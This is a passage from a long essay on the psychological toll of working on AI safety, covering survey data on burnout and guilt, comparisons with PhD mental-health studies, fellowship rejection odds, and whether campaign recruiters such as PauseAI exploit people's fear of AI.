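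The high and the later guilt may both come partly from a person's belief that they might be one of the few people who can make a difference. Rodriguez admitted to having this feeling, "a bit of a saviour complex", and she thinks it contributes to her guilt about resting. A person who takes up AI safety to relieve despair could come to feel important but also guilty about taking a weekend off.

This account resembles the one Hoggett and Randall heard from climate activists, which also began with an exciting awakening and led to a crisis. But therapists meet people who need therapy, and a researcher who felt a high, calmed down and has been fairly content since has no reason to see one. The therapists can therefore describe how people get into trouble, but don't know how many do.

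### What Greenberg's survey found

Greenberg's survey covers people who may never have seen a therapist. About 60 to 110 people from the various causes answered each question. The number varied because some questions were optional and some respondents stopped partway. Most respondents were between 25 and 45 and had been in their field for less than ten years. The median respondent chose six items from a list of psychological difficulties connected with their work.

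| Difficulty | Share reporting it |
|---|---|
| Switching off from work or keeping boundaries around it | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome (a secret fear of not being good enough) | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Relationship difficulties | 28% |
| Fear of death, their own or other people's | 22% |

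In addition, 52% said that these difficulties harmed their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Yet very few seemed to have generalised anxiety disorder or major depression. Rodriguez found this surprising, but Greenberg said that people can struggle a good deal without meeting the criteria for either disorder.

The burnout figure is less precise than it looks because, as Greenberg said, the word can mean anything from lost motivation to being too stressed to function. Someone who was merely tired could have chosen it, without the detachment and loss of accomplishment that Maslach described. People may also select problems from a checklist that they might not have brought up themselves. While 32% chose loneliness and 28% chose relationship difficulties, only about 13% raised either subject in open-ended answers. Similarly, 22% chose fear of death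 from the list, but only about 9% wrote about it in open-ended answers.

With so few answers, a figure like 59% could be off by roughly 9 to 12 percentage points in either direction by chance, even in a random sample. These respondents chose whether to take part, so the figure could also be biased.

The survey can't show whether changing career helped, because Greenberg's team didn't measure respondents' distress beforehand. If 70% had been anxious before they started this work, a figure of 54% afterwards would be an improvement, but if only 40% had been, it would suggest that the work did harm. The survey also had no comparison group of equally worried people who had kept their old jobs. The results for people working on AI could be better or worse than these combined figures.

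Greenberg also asked what had helped. Of the things they had tried, people were most likely to single out therapy, medication, and talking to friends or family. When he asked what they would tell a similar person entering the field, many recommended having friends outside it and acting on early warning signs such as bad sleep. These are standard remedies for overwork, and people can use them without believing that AI is any less dangerous.

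### The stakes or the contracts

People who work on AI safety disagree about why so many of them struggle. Some attribute it to believing that everyone might die, feeling responsible for preventing it, and having relatives who think they have joined a cult. Greenberg expects worry to be especially common when a subject feels enormous, changes quickly and carries a sense of moral duty.

Others think AI safety has reproduced the bad working conditions of an early academic career, with short contracts, intense competition, long hours and colleagues who admire overwork. They suspect that the first explanation is popular partly because it is flattering.

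The point about contracts has some merit. MATS, a research fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors, ran for ten weeks in autumn 2026. Over 80% of its fellows receive a 6- to 12-month extension, with a stipend of $7,680 a month. The stipend keeps them far from poverty, but they may still have to look for their next position within the year.

Those who blame working conditions also cite figures for PhD students and postdocs that look much like Greenberg's, but the resemblance is weaker than it seems because the figures measure different things. The 68% in his survey who have trouble switching off are usually compared with the 78% of graduate students who, according to Inside Higher Ed, ranked difficulty maintaining work-life balance among their top five concerns. When Nature later asked PhD students about this difficulty, 41% were very concerned, and Wonkhe gives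 37% for the same worry among UK PhD students. People in Greenberg's survey look slightly better off than academics if one uses the 78% figure, but nearly twice as badly off if one uses the 37% figure.

Comparing how many people considered leaving has similar problems. In a Nature survey of more than 7,600 postdocs, 51% had considered leaving active research over work-related mental health concerns, while 45% of Greenberg's respondents had considered leaving or cutting back. But Nature ran its survey in the middle of the pandemic, when universities were freezing recruitment, and six in ten of its respondents thought the pandemic had worsened their prospects. Greenberg's figure also includes people who only considered working less.

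The best academic source on depression is Satinsky, Kimura and colleagues (2021), *Systematic review and meta-analysis of depression, anxiety, and suicidal ideation*. They combined 16 studies and estimated that 24% of PhD students had clinically significant symptoms of depression. Individual studies ranged from 10% to 47%. The estimate for anxiety was 17%. They note that screening questionnaires pick up about twice as many cases of depression as clinical interviews do.

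Greenberg's 29% isn't a rate of clinical depression, because a person who felt hopeless about AI policy could have chosen "hopelessness or depression" while eating and sleeping normally. Very few of his respondents showed signs of a disorder, so they may be less likely than PhD students to have one. Or the number may be low because people who became seriously ill left the field before he could survey them.

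Swedish health records provide better evidence that ordinary academic work can harm people's mental health. *PhD studies hurt mental health, but less than previously feared* (Keloharju, Knüpfer and colleagues, 2024) compared PhD students with master's graduates who didn't do a PhD, from four years before the PhD students started to four years after. In a given year, 6.7% of the PhD students were diagnosed with depression or received medication for it, compared with 5.6% of the others. Trends in depression had been similar in the two groups before the PhD, so the researchers attribute the whole gap to the PhD.

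*The impact of PhD studies on mental health* (Bergvall, Fernström and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion from prescriptions. Before starting a PhD, students used psychiatric medication about as much as comparable master's graduates. By the fifth year of the PhD, their use was 40% higher than before they started, and it then fell when most of them graduated. The researchers told Lund University that doing a PhD was probably the main cause, rather than the kind of people who enrol.

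A demanding job can therefore damage people's mental health without any threat of extinction. But Swedish PhD students are university employees with strong legal protections, so insecure contracts can't fully explain the harm to them. The gap in treated depression was only about one person in 90. Nobody has done the same study for AI safety, where the stakes could add to the harm.

To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare people who work on AI safety with people who do similar technical work on something harmless, in both secure and insecure jobs. For example, average distress on a 100-point scale might be 20 among ordinary software engineers with permanent jobs and 35 among those on short contracts, compared with 25 and 40 in AI safety. Insecurity would then account for 15 points and the subject for 5. The researchers would also have to measure everyone's distress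 before they took the job, as the Swedish studies did, and ask about fear of AI separately from general mood.

Even then, the causes could be hard to separate. Someone may accept a ten-week contract and work every weekend because they think the next three years are decisive. If researchers compared only people with the same hours and contracts, they would miss this part of the belief's effect.

This dispute affects how funders could help. Longer contracts could help if short ones are the main problem, but if the main problem is fear of AI, a three-year contract might give people job security without making them less afraid.

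### When relief depends on an offer

Everyone in this comparison so far has had a job, but a frightened person who plans to feel better by working on AI safety must first get hired.

Suppose Priya applies to five programmes that each accept 5% of applicants, and that their decisions are independent. The chance that all five reject her is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, so her chance of at least one offer is about 23%. She would need 14 applications for a better than even chance of an offer.

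An acceptance rate of 5% is realistic for a well-known fellowship. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 2,203 people applied for summer 2026 and 126 received offers, which is 5.7%. Mentors ranked another 63 people whom the programme put on a waiting list. Part-time programmes accept more. In SPAR's *Advice for applying*, a guide from a programme that matches newcomers with research mentors, the acceptance rates for autumn 2025 depend on how many projects people applied to:

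- 1–2 projects: 13%
- 3–5 projects: 20%
- 6–10 projects: 33%

SPAR's mentors evaluate each application separately, but an applicant's chances across projects aren't statistically independent. If someone who applies to one or two projects has a 13% chance of a place, independent chances would give a person with eight applications about a 52% chance. The actual figure for that group was 33%. An applicant brings the same strengths and weaknesses to every application, and people who apply widely may differ from those who don't.

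The 5% could be an average of 20 strong applicants in every 100, who have a 25% chance at each programme, and 80 others who have no chance. After five applications, a strong applicant would have a 76% chance of at least one offer, and the others would still have no chance. Across the whole group, the chance would be about 15%, not 23%. Priya doesn't know which kind of applicant she is, and will probably blame herself more with each rejection.

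Applications also take time. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), an applicant reports spending 22 hours on MATS alone, including 13 on applications to particular research groups, and not getting in. The same person was at first rejected by every SPAR project they had applied to. Then two mentors who had interviewed them got in touch, surprised that they had no place. There had been a misunderstanding about how the selection worked, and the applicant ended up joining, so it would have been a mistake to read the first email as a judgment of their ability.

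Jobs for beginners are scarcer than fellowships. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) counted 69 advertised openings at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June. Only about four (6%) were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had an explicitly senior title. The count leaves out the large AI companies and unadvertised jobs, but a newcomer is unlikely to hear about unadvertised jobs.

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders to find out what was limiting the field. The field was mainly short of senior people who could supervise juniors. Organisations therefore hired people who needed little supervision, and relied heavily on recommendations from colleagues they trusted. Several interviewees expected AI tools to reduce the demand for junior technical staff within a few years.

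These findings help explain a complaint that many rejected applicants share. Nick (2026), in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, asked why jobs on supposedly neglected problems attract hundreds of candidates with elite credentials. Conor Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, replied that impressive candidates often don't fit the particular role, and that a field can need more people while its organisations lack the managers to absorb them. Both points are reasonable, but a frightened person who has heard that the world needs their help, and is then rejected by five employers, may still feel unneeded. One commenter with small children and a demanding job wrote that, on bad days, the movement didn't seem intended for someone like them.

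The figures are much more encouraging for people who do get in. MATS reports that 80% of those who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security. Constellation reports that over 80% of the first cohort of its Astra fellowship work full-time in the field. Neither figure includes rejected applicants. If the summer 2026 MATS fellows do equally well, about 100 of the 2,203 applicants, or fewer than 5%, will enter the field by that route. Others will find another way in, but it can be slow. *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* describes how someone from outside research and policy spent six months treating their paid work as a side project while they tried to switch. They had promising leads but no confirmed contract.

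Rejection might leave Priya worse off than before she applied. She still has her original fear, and she has learned that the remedy she chose isn't open to her. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a review of rejection letters from more than 20 organisations, warns that repeated rejection can discourage people so much that they leave the field. Almost every letter told applicants to apply again, and many organisations sent the same letter to people who had nearly got in and people who had no chance. A few organisations did better. ML4Good, which runs introductory courses, has seven versions for different kinds of applicants, and MATS gave one person who had reached the third round detailed comments on their test.

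A rejection letter with specific feedback helps applicants decide what to do next. Those who learn that they were close can reasonably try again, and those who learn that they applied for the wrong kind of work can look elsewhere. Applicants who get a form letter have to guess why they were rejected, and anxious people may assume the worst.

Priya would do better to choose an activity that helps her whether or not anyone hires her, such as taking a short course, repeating a published experiment, or meeting other people who are learning the same things. If she enjoys the work, she benefits before any committee considers her application. If her relief depended on having a place, even an acceptance would help only for a while, because a ten-week fellow soon has to apply for something else.

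A fellowship with a waiting list could test whether getting a place relieves distress. MATS's mentors thought both the 126 people with offers and the 63 on the waiting list were good enough to rank. If the programme asked all of them about their fear of AI before the decisions and again a year later, it could compare groups that were fairly similar to begin with. But with these numbers it could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.4 standard deviations, so it would probably need to combine several years of data.

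### Leaving university, savings and children

Some people make large sacrifices before they have an offer. A student who leaves university to look for AI safety work faces the same odds as Priya, but without a degree to fall back on. They may not need to leave. MATS's 2026 summer programme ran from June to August and paid a $15,000 stipend, so a student who won a place could find out whether the work suited them and return to class in the autumn. Rehman kept a similar option open by putting her degree on hold.

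Satinsky and colleagues cite estimates that 30% to 50% of PhD students drop out, depending on the country and subject. Some of the students who leave a doctorate for AI safety would have left anyway, and fear of AI may have affected what they did next more than their decision to leave.

Therapists told Rodriguez that many patients struggle with ordinary decisions about children, retirement savings, where to live and how much to give away. Short AI timelines make these decisions harder. A 25-year-old who expects catastrophe or complete upheaval within ten years may see no point in a pension. If he stops saving $5,000 a year for five years and nothing terrible happens, he will have about $152,000 less at 65, assuming investments grow by 5% a year after inflation. Even if he thinks there is only a 50% chance that he will live to need the money, he is giving up an expected $76,000 to spend $25,000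 now. That could be sensible if the $25,000 pays for retraining. If he stopped because saving felt pointless, he made the decision out of despair, and at 40 he will have the missing savings to worry about as well.

Having children is harder to postpone safely. A three-year delay matters little to most 25-year-olds, but it could leave a 39-year-old unable to have them. Rodriguez mentioned people who consider waiting because the next few years may be the most important of their careers. If AI still seems about to transform the world when those years are over, they will have the same reason to wait again.

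Rodriguez decided to become a mother. She said she first had to grieve for the part of her that wanted to work 80 hours a week because it seemed the most moral thing to do. Greenberg thinks that the longer people neglect an important value, the more strongly they feel its pull, and that this is one cause of burnout. In his view, someone who gives up a family, friends and financial security for AI safety may end up doing less for it. This is a plausible guess based on his experience, though plenty of people without children or savings work happily for decades. But people who give these things up in their first excited months are deciding when the loss feels smallest.

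### Resigning from an AI company

Some people respond to AI risk by leaving their jobs at AI companies. Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril". In September, Jacob Coxon left the same company, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" in a race toward superintelligence. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the public reaction to these and earlier departures.

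Neither warning shows how distressed the two men were, or whether leaving made them feel better. A resignation could serve any of the three kinds of coping. An employee might leave to put pressure on the company, to get away from a subject that distresses them, or to stop taking part in something they think is wrong. They might also leave because of a quarrel or a better offer, and say what they believe about AI as they go.

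People who agree about the danger can still disagree about whether to leave an AI company. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed Coxon's claim. He put the odds of extinction within a decade above 10% and said that the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Two other safety researchers there also supported Coxon's account. People trying to reduce the same risk could stay because they think they can do more good inside, or leave because they think their presence makes a reckless project look responsible.

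An employee can decide whether to resign but has little control over what follows. Sharma's post received roughly a million views in 48 hours, and Coxon's passed 100 million within days. Lichtenberg thinks the difference had more to do with timing than with the argument, since public opinion had turned against data centres between the two posts. Someone who hoped to feel better by changing the industry's course could have argued as well as Coxon but posted when Sharma did, and been disappointed.

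Employees have also tried to change things without leaving. In July 2026, more than 1,100 people at leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders, signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Signing a letter doesn't change a person's income or daily exposure to the problem. They can still resign later, whereas someone who resigns may never regain access to the systems that worried them.

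## Whether recruiters exploit people's anxiety

People who join a campaign or apply for an AI safety job have usually heard from someone how serious the danger is and what they could do about it. The organisation that invites them gains a volunteer or an applicant, whether or not their fear goes away. Some critics suspect that these organisations benefit from fear they helped to create.

### Persuasion, manipulation and exploitation

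Persuading someone means giving them reasons and leaving the decision to them. An organiser persuades a worried nurse if he shows her evidence that AI is dangerous, explains what his group does, and lets her decide whether to come along.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes three main views of what makes influence manipulative. The first is that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning, as subliminal advertising would if it worked. The second is that it tricks people into a mistake, such as a false belief or a fear out of proportion to the danger. The third is that it puts pressure on people that falls short of coercion, for example through nagging or guilt. Typical tactics include making someone more afraid of one option, or making them feel bad about themselves and then presenting a choice as a way to feel better.

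Frightening someone isn't always manipulative. Graphic warnings about smoking don't obviously manipulate smokers, even those who already know the facts. On the trickery view, it depends on whether the fear fits the danger, which is hard to settle for AI because people disagree about the danger. Suppose the organiser sincerely thinks extinction is 90% likely and terrifies the nurse, but the danger turns out to have been slight. Some philosophers would say he didn't manipulate her, because he believed the danger was that great, while others judge by the actual danger and would say he manipulated her without knowing it.

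Exploitation means taking unfair advantage of someone, or using their vulnerability for one's own benefit, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001). The victim may agree to the deal and even gain from it. If a passer-by charges a hiker who is dying of thirst $1,000 for a bottle of water, he exploits her even though she is better off for buying it. Wood (1995), in *Exploitation*, argues that exploitation is not by definition wrong. In his view, it means making use of a person by taking advantage of a vulnerability, which people usually consider shameful to do and degrading to suffer.

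A recruiter can exploit someone's anxiety without lying. An organiser might know that a man has hardly slept since he read about AI. She tells him that the danger is real, that her group is short of people, and that it could use him on Tuesday, Thursday and all weekend. All of this may be true, but she is asking when he is least able to refuse.

### How fear appeals work

A fear appeal is a message that describes a danger in order to move people to a recommended action. In an influential model that communication researcher Kim Witte proposed in 1992, people first judge how bad the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. They ignore the message unless they are worried, in which case they consider whether the recommended action would work and whether they could do it. People who answer yes to both try to reduce the danger. The others try to get rid of the fear by avoiding the subject,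 denying the danger or dismissing whoever warned them.

The model predicts that people will throw away a leaflet that says only that AI could kill their children, and will respond better to one that also explains how to get a meeting with their legislator and why such meetings have worked.

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined experiments from 127 articles, with 27,372 participants in 248 separate samples. Each experiment compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none. The table gives the effects on attitudes, intentions and behaviour, in standard deviations.

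| Type of message | Effect |
|---|---|
| All fear appeals | 0.29 |
| With a statement that people can act, or that acting works | 0.43 |
| Without such a statement | 0.21 |
| Recommending something people do once | 0.43 |
| Recommending something people do repeatedly | 0.21 |

An effect of 0.29 means that the average person who saw the frightening message was closer to its recommendation than about 61% of the comparison group.

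These results support only part of Witte's model. Messages worked about twice as well when they told people they could do something useful, although the comparison is between different experiments, which may have differed in other ways. But messages without that reassurance still persuaded people on average, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. The University of Waterloo's *5c. Fear Appeals in Health Communication Campaigns* contrasts these findings with a 2013 meta-analysis of just six studies, which was much less favourable to fear appeals.

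Making a message more than moderately frightening did not seem to increase its effect. In 21 samples that compared high and moderate levels of frightening content, the difference was −0.05, though with so few samples it could have been anywhere from −0.34 to 0.24.

A message can persuade people without relieving their distress. In the 71 samples where researchers asked people how afraid they were, the frightening messages raised fear by a standard deviation, over three times the average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Tannenbaum and colleagues counted a message as backfiring only if it persuaded people less than the comparison did. A message that got someone to sign up for a campaign and then kept them awake for a month would count as a success. The meta-analysis also didn't cover whether people became less afraid after acting.

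Applying these results to AI requires extrapolation, because about 80% of the samples concerned health and only 13 concerned the environment or society. In about four in five samples, the outcome was measured on the same day. Fear is therefore probably more effective for getting an immediate signature than for keeping someone in a demanding job for three years.

### PauseAI's page on the psychology of existential risk

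PauseAI wrote *The difficult psychology of existential risk* partly to help its advocates become "more convincing, effective and empathetic". It suggests making the risk more personal for people who feel the end of the world isn't a big deal, and adds, "All the people you care about will die." PauseAI also thinks people should react to extinction risk more as they would to a life-or-death emergency.

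Towards the end, PauseAI describes how people feel when the danger sinks in. It compares the feeling to getting a cancer diagnosis and says people feel too small to tackle such a big problem. Under the next heading, "But you can help!", PauseAI assures readers that writing a letter, going to a protest, donating or joining a community is not that hard and has "a real impact", and then invites them to join.

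This closely follows Witte's recipe, in which the threat is severe and personal and the recommended actions are easy and effective. PauseAI's *Take action* offers similar reassurance, calling emails to politicians "completely overpowered".

The order of the page proves little about PauseAI's intentions, because someone who sincerely wanted to warn and help people would use the same order, just as a fire-safety leaflet describes the smoke before it lists the exits. The author admits to stress and anxiety, which suggests real alarm. The advice to make the threat personal is meant for people who feel little, not those already terrified, though an advocate may not be able to tell them apart. PauseAI asks its advocates to be patient with people in denial, and it never promises that joining will make anyone less afraid.

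The page is harder to defend where PauseAI gives no evidence for the "real impact" and where it explains disbelief mostly by fear, denial and the comfort of other explanations. Some sceptics probably are in denial, but others have arguments, and a newcomer who accepts PauseAI's explanation may start to treat her own doubts as signs of fear or denial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists making someone doubt their own judgment among the typical tactics.

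PauseAI may not have intended this. But the philosopher Michael Klenk thinks manipulation can be a kind of negligence, in which someone influences people without caring whether the method shows them good reasons. The page doesn't show whether its author cared.

### The charge, premise by premise

The case against recruiters can be set out as an argument:

1. Recruits are distressed about AI.
2. The recruiter's message deepens that distress or makes use of it.
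3. The recruiter offers relief in return for labour or a change of career.
4. The evidence that either brings relief is weak.
5. The organisation gains.
6. Therefore, the organisation exploits its recruits.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. A physiotherapist's patients are in pain, she warns them what will happen if they do nothing, and she earns money by offering relief. If she suggests an exercise and tells them it is poorly tested, she hasn't exploited anyone. The argument also needs the premise that the recruiter's advantage is unfair. It could be unfair because the recruiter promises more than the evidence supports, asks for a commitment the person is too distressed to judge, or makes it hard to leave.

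The other premises are true of some recruits and recruiters but not all. A founding director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half of those who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. They may be angry or worried, but most probably don't have the kind of distress the argument is about.

Talk of extinction tends to frighten people, but a campaign to prevent it can hardly avoid the subject. One person who spent about a year at PauseAI had hoped to recruit people over issues such as copyright and persuade them about the risk of extinction later. But when the organisers of an 80,000-member Facebook group opposed to generative AI in art shared PauseAI's material, nobody responded. This person now thinks the threat of extinction should always be the main message.

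The original plan was closer to manipulation than PauseAI's use of fear is, because it would have hidden the recruiters' main concern from the people they recruited. Some philosophers think that hiding one's real intentions is what makes influence manipulative. A cynic might still conclude that PauseAI uses fear because nothing else works.

The clearest offer of relief is the PauseAI volunteer's slogan. The volunteer gives this advice to people who have already joined, so it isn't exactly a recruiting pitch, though it could keep them working. Organizations mostly promise other things on their official recruiting pages.

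The evidence that activism or a career in AI safety relieves distress about AI risk is weak. Recruiters aren't exploiting people's anxiety if they admit this.

Organisations certainly gain from volunteers. PauseAI reports that since 2023 it has built a community of thousands, with a presence in more than 15 countries, on about $600,000. It could hardly have done so without unpaid work. PauseAI US looks for volunteers to run local groups for 5 to 10 hours a week, and ten hours is about a quarter of a full-time working week.

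Training programmes gain even from people they reject, because a larger pool of applicants lets them be more selective. MATS made no offer to 2,077 of its applicants for summer 2026. If they spent an average of five hours each on their applications, that adds up to over 10,000 unpaid hours.

An organisation can exploit people for a cause they believe in. A campaigner could reply that recruitment benefits a cause the recruits share, which is partly right, since someone who works to prevent human extinction is also working in her own interest. But a growing organisation also gains donations, influence and salaries for its staff.

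The argument therefore fails against recruiters in general but could succeed against a particular one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Benjamin Ferguson holds that someone exploits another person only if they gain unfairly and believe, or should have believed, that their gain wrongs that person. A recruiter who has watched five volunteers burn out and still promises relief probably meets the belief condition, while one who felt better after joining and repeats the slogan in good faith may not.

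### Critics of doom rhetoric

Some critics worry more about how frightening messages affect people than about who gains from them. An opinion piece in City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, lists four warning signs of radicalisation: youthful disaffection, preoccupation with abstract risks, certainty of being right, and a community that keeps raising the moral stakes. The piece, a response to Sam Kirchner's disappearance, describes a Stop AI protest where someone dressed as an OpenAI robot pretended to shoot a handcuffed man in the head.

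One disappearance isn't enough evidence to judge how often such rhetoric leads to violence, and Stop AI didn't profit from it. But the mock shooting is hard to defend even as a warning. It doesn't explain how AI could cause a catastrophe, and if the results on moderate and high levels of fear apply here, it probably wouldn't persuade more people than a calmer protest.

Another critic, a college graduate who had followed the subject since the 2023 open letter, described in an online discussion the "blood chilling dread" he felt at headlines about AI, and said ordinary people felt like passengers with no control. A PauseAI volunteer replied that people can do many things to help, and recommended the *Take action* page. The graduate felt this slightly missed his point. He thought repeated warnings and pickets eventually leave people either indifferent or overwhelmed, and said he had often spiralled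 into severe depression and anxiety. He wanted campaigners to begin with problems people can already see, such as deepfakes, and to publicise their victories at least as much as the danger.

The volunteer's reply was kind and may well have helped other readers. But it shows how easily a recruiter can respond to someone who describes feeling dread by just giving them things to do.

### Replies to the critics

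Campaigners can reply that the fear is warranted. If Evan Hubinger of Anthropic is right about the odds of extinction, people who feel calm about AI are probably misinformed, and a campaign that kept them calm would not help them.

This justifies frightening people to some extent, but not in every way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation points out that a man on a crowded subway car can't avoid bumping into people, but that this doesn't entitle him to shove a rival for a job out of the door. Similarly, a campaigner can't describe extinction without alarming some listeners, but she can choose not to describe it to a panicking teenager at midnight.

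Silence about AI risk can also isolate people who are already afraid. The PauseAI volunteer and Laiba Rehman, the astrophysics student, were both frightened before they became active campaigners. If nobody had talked about the danger in public, they might have had nobody to share their fear with. This is a good reason to discuss the risk openly, but it has no bearing on how much work a group should ask of someone who is frightened.

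Recruits also consent, and many of them benefit. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* describes an attendee who came away from a PauseAI conference proud, more optimistic, and more willing to do similar work. But consent counts for less if a recruiter got it with a false promise, and people can benefit from a deal and still be exploited, like the hiker in the desert.

Some philosophers defend the recruiter with the non-worseness claim. They argue that if a group has the right to ignore a person, dealing with that person on terms that both accept and both gain from can't be worse than ignoring them, provided it harms nobody else. Most philosophers who study exploitation doubt this.

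Suppose a lonely man joins a group and gains friendships worth 10 units of wellbeing to him, but the group takes up so much of his time that he loses 8. He is still 2 units better off than if the group had ignored him. If the group could have managed with a quarter of that time, he would have lost only 2 units, and that fair deal would have left him 8 units better off.

A recruiter who expects extinction might argue that the stakes justify manipulation. Most philosophers accept that manipulation is sometimes justified, for example when an interrogator manipulates a terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. But the terrorist planted the bomb, whereas a frightened student has done nothing wrong. The interrogator also saves a city if he succeeds, while one more volunteer changes the odds of extinction very slightly. And even an interrogator should prefer an honest method if one would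 work, and a recruiter nearly always has one that would.

The best reply to the critics is that some people in the movement already put the recruit first. The PauseAI volunteer tells people in crisis to recover, and Elmore argues against constant panic in *Freaking out about x-risk doesn't help*. Recruiters who follow this advice give up labour they could have had.

### A student, a professional and a volunteer

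Elin is 20 and has stopped going to lectures. She sleeps four hours a night and tells the organiser of a campus group that she can't stop thinking about extinction. He says taking action cured his anxiety, and asks her to spend ten hours a week leading the group next term.

The organiser may be sincere, but he knows she is in crisis, he is promising relief he can't be sure of, and his group would gain a leader. She is also in no state to judge whether she can do the job. If she collapses in November, the group may collapse too, which would add to her guilt. By Ferguson's standard this is probably exploitation, because the organiser should have realised he was wronging her.

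Turning Elin away would not be much better, because she might benefit from company and a small task, as people with depression often do. The organiser could ask whether she has seen a doctor, invite her to a meeting and, if she wants, let her hand out leaflets with someone else for an hour. He could wait until she is sleeping properly before he mentions leadership.

Viktor is 41 and analyses data for a hospital. He worries about AI but sleeps well, and has saved enough to live on for a year. A careers adviser tells him that his chances of getting a fellowship or an entry-level job are slim, and that the work might not ease his worry. He resigns, applies for a year without success, and returns to hospital work at a lower salary.

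Viktor has lost more than Elin would if she led the group for a month and quit. But the adviser hasn't exploited him, because he knew the odds, was in a fit state to weigh them, and could have stopped at any time. That judgment might change if the adviser's funding depended on how many people she persuaded to apply and she hadn't told him. An adviser can give accurate odds and still mislead someone by leaving out the reasons not to change careers.

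Tomas has volunteered for two years and answers messages at 2 a.m. At the monthly meeting, the coordinator calls him an inspiration because he never takes a day off, and everyone applauds.

Tomas and the other 15 people in the room learn from the praise that the group values him for not resting, even though nobody has lied to him, promised him relief or asked him to work at night. If he usually works 30 hours a week and the group asked for ten, it gets 20 extra hours from him. Whether this is exploitation depends on what the coordinator knows. If Tomas enjoys the work and sleeps until ten, she has only been careless about the example she sets. If he has told her that he feels worthless on his days off, she is using that feeling to get more work out of him, even if she works just as hard herself. She could instead praise him for training someone to cover for him.

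### Tests for fair recruitment

An organisation can avoid unfair advantage by being honest about relief, disclosing the costs, letting people stop, and helping those who don't join.

An honest recruiter could say that some people feel better after joining and some feel worse, and that nobody has measured which is more common in AI campaigns. Recruiters should be equally careful about claims of influence, because fear appeals work better when people believe the recommended action is effective, which gives recruiters an incentive to exaggerate its effect. A recruiter tempted to call emails "overpowered" could instead say that an email takes ten minutes, that one state legislator introduced a bill after meeting a volunteer, and that most emails have no such visible result.

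PauseAI already tells potential volunteers how much time it is asking for. Its advertisements for volunteer roles, such as editing videos or welcoming new members, specify two to five hours a week for three months. It also suggests options ranging from five minutes of sharing posts to five days a week of developing strategy. It could also warn volunteers that they may spend more time thinking about the danger, and that some activists burn out. A career adviser would need to mention acceptance rates, how many months the person is likely to go without pay, and how hard it would be to return to their old job.

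A three-month term is reasonable if people can leave in week five without anyone making them feel guilty. A group can make this easier by giving each important job to two people. PauseAI Australia does something similar for meetings with politicians, where an experienced volunteer can go with someone or in their place.

Friendships make leaving harder, as some burned-out activists found. PauseAI says in its guide for local organisers that the best volunteers are often friends, classmates and colleagues, that personal contact works best, and that good organising includes social activities such as drinks after a meeting. This is sensible advice, and friends are also most likely to notice when someone is struggling. A group could make leaving easier by inviting former volunteers to the drinks and keeping in touch with them.

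A candid pitch may attract fewer recruits, and some campaigners will object to that when time is short, but recruits who know what to expect may also stay longer. For example, a candid pitch would leave a group with more volunteers after a year if it brought in 60 people and 25 stayed, while a glowing one brought in 100 and 20 stayed. Nobody knows whether the real figures look like this. A large group could find out by randomly choosing which pitch each website visitor sees, then comparing sign-ups, departures and distress six months later.

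Help for frightened people should not depend on whether they join a campaign. Someone who can find sympathy only in a campaign is like a hiker who has to accept the price of water because only one person is selling it. When a frightened person comes to a meeting and decides not to volunteer, the organiser can still listen, suggest a doctor or therapist, and call a few days later to ask how they are, without mentioning the next protest.
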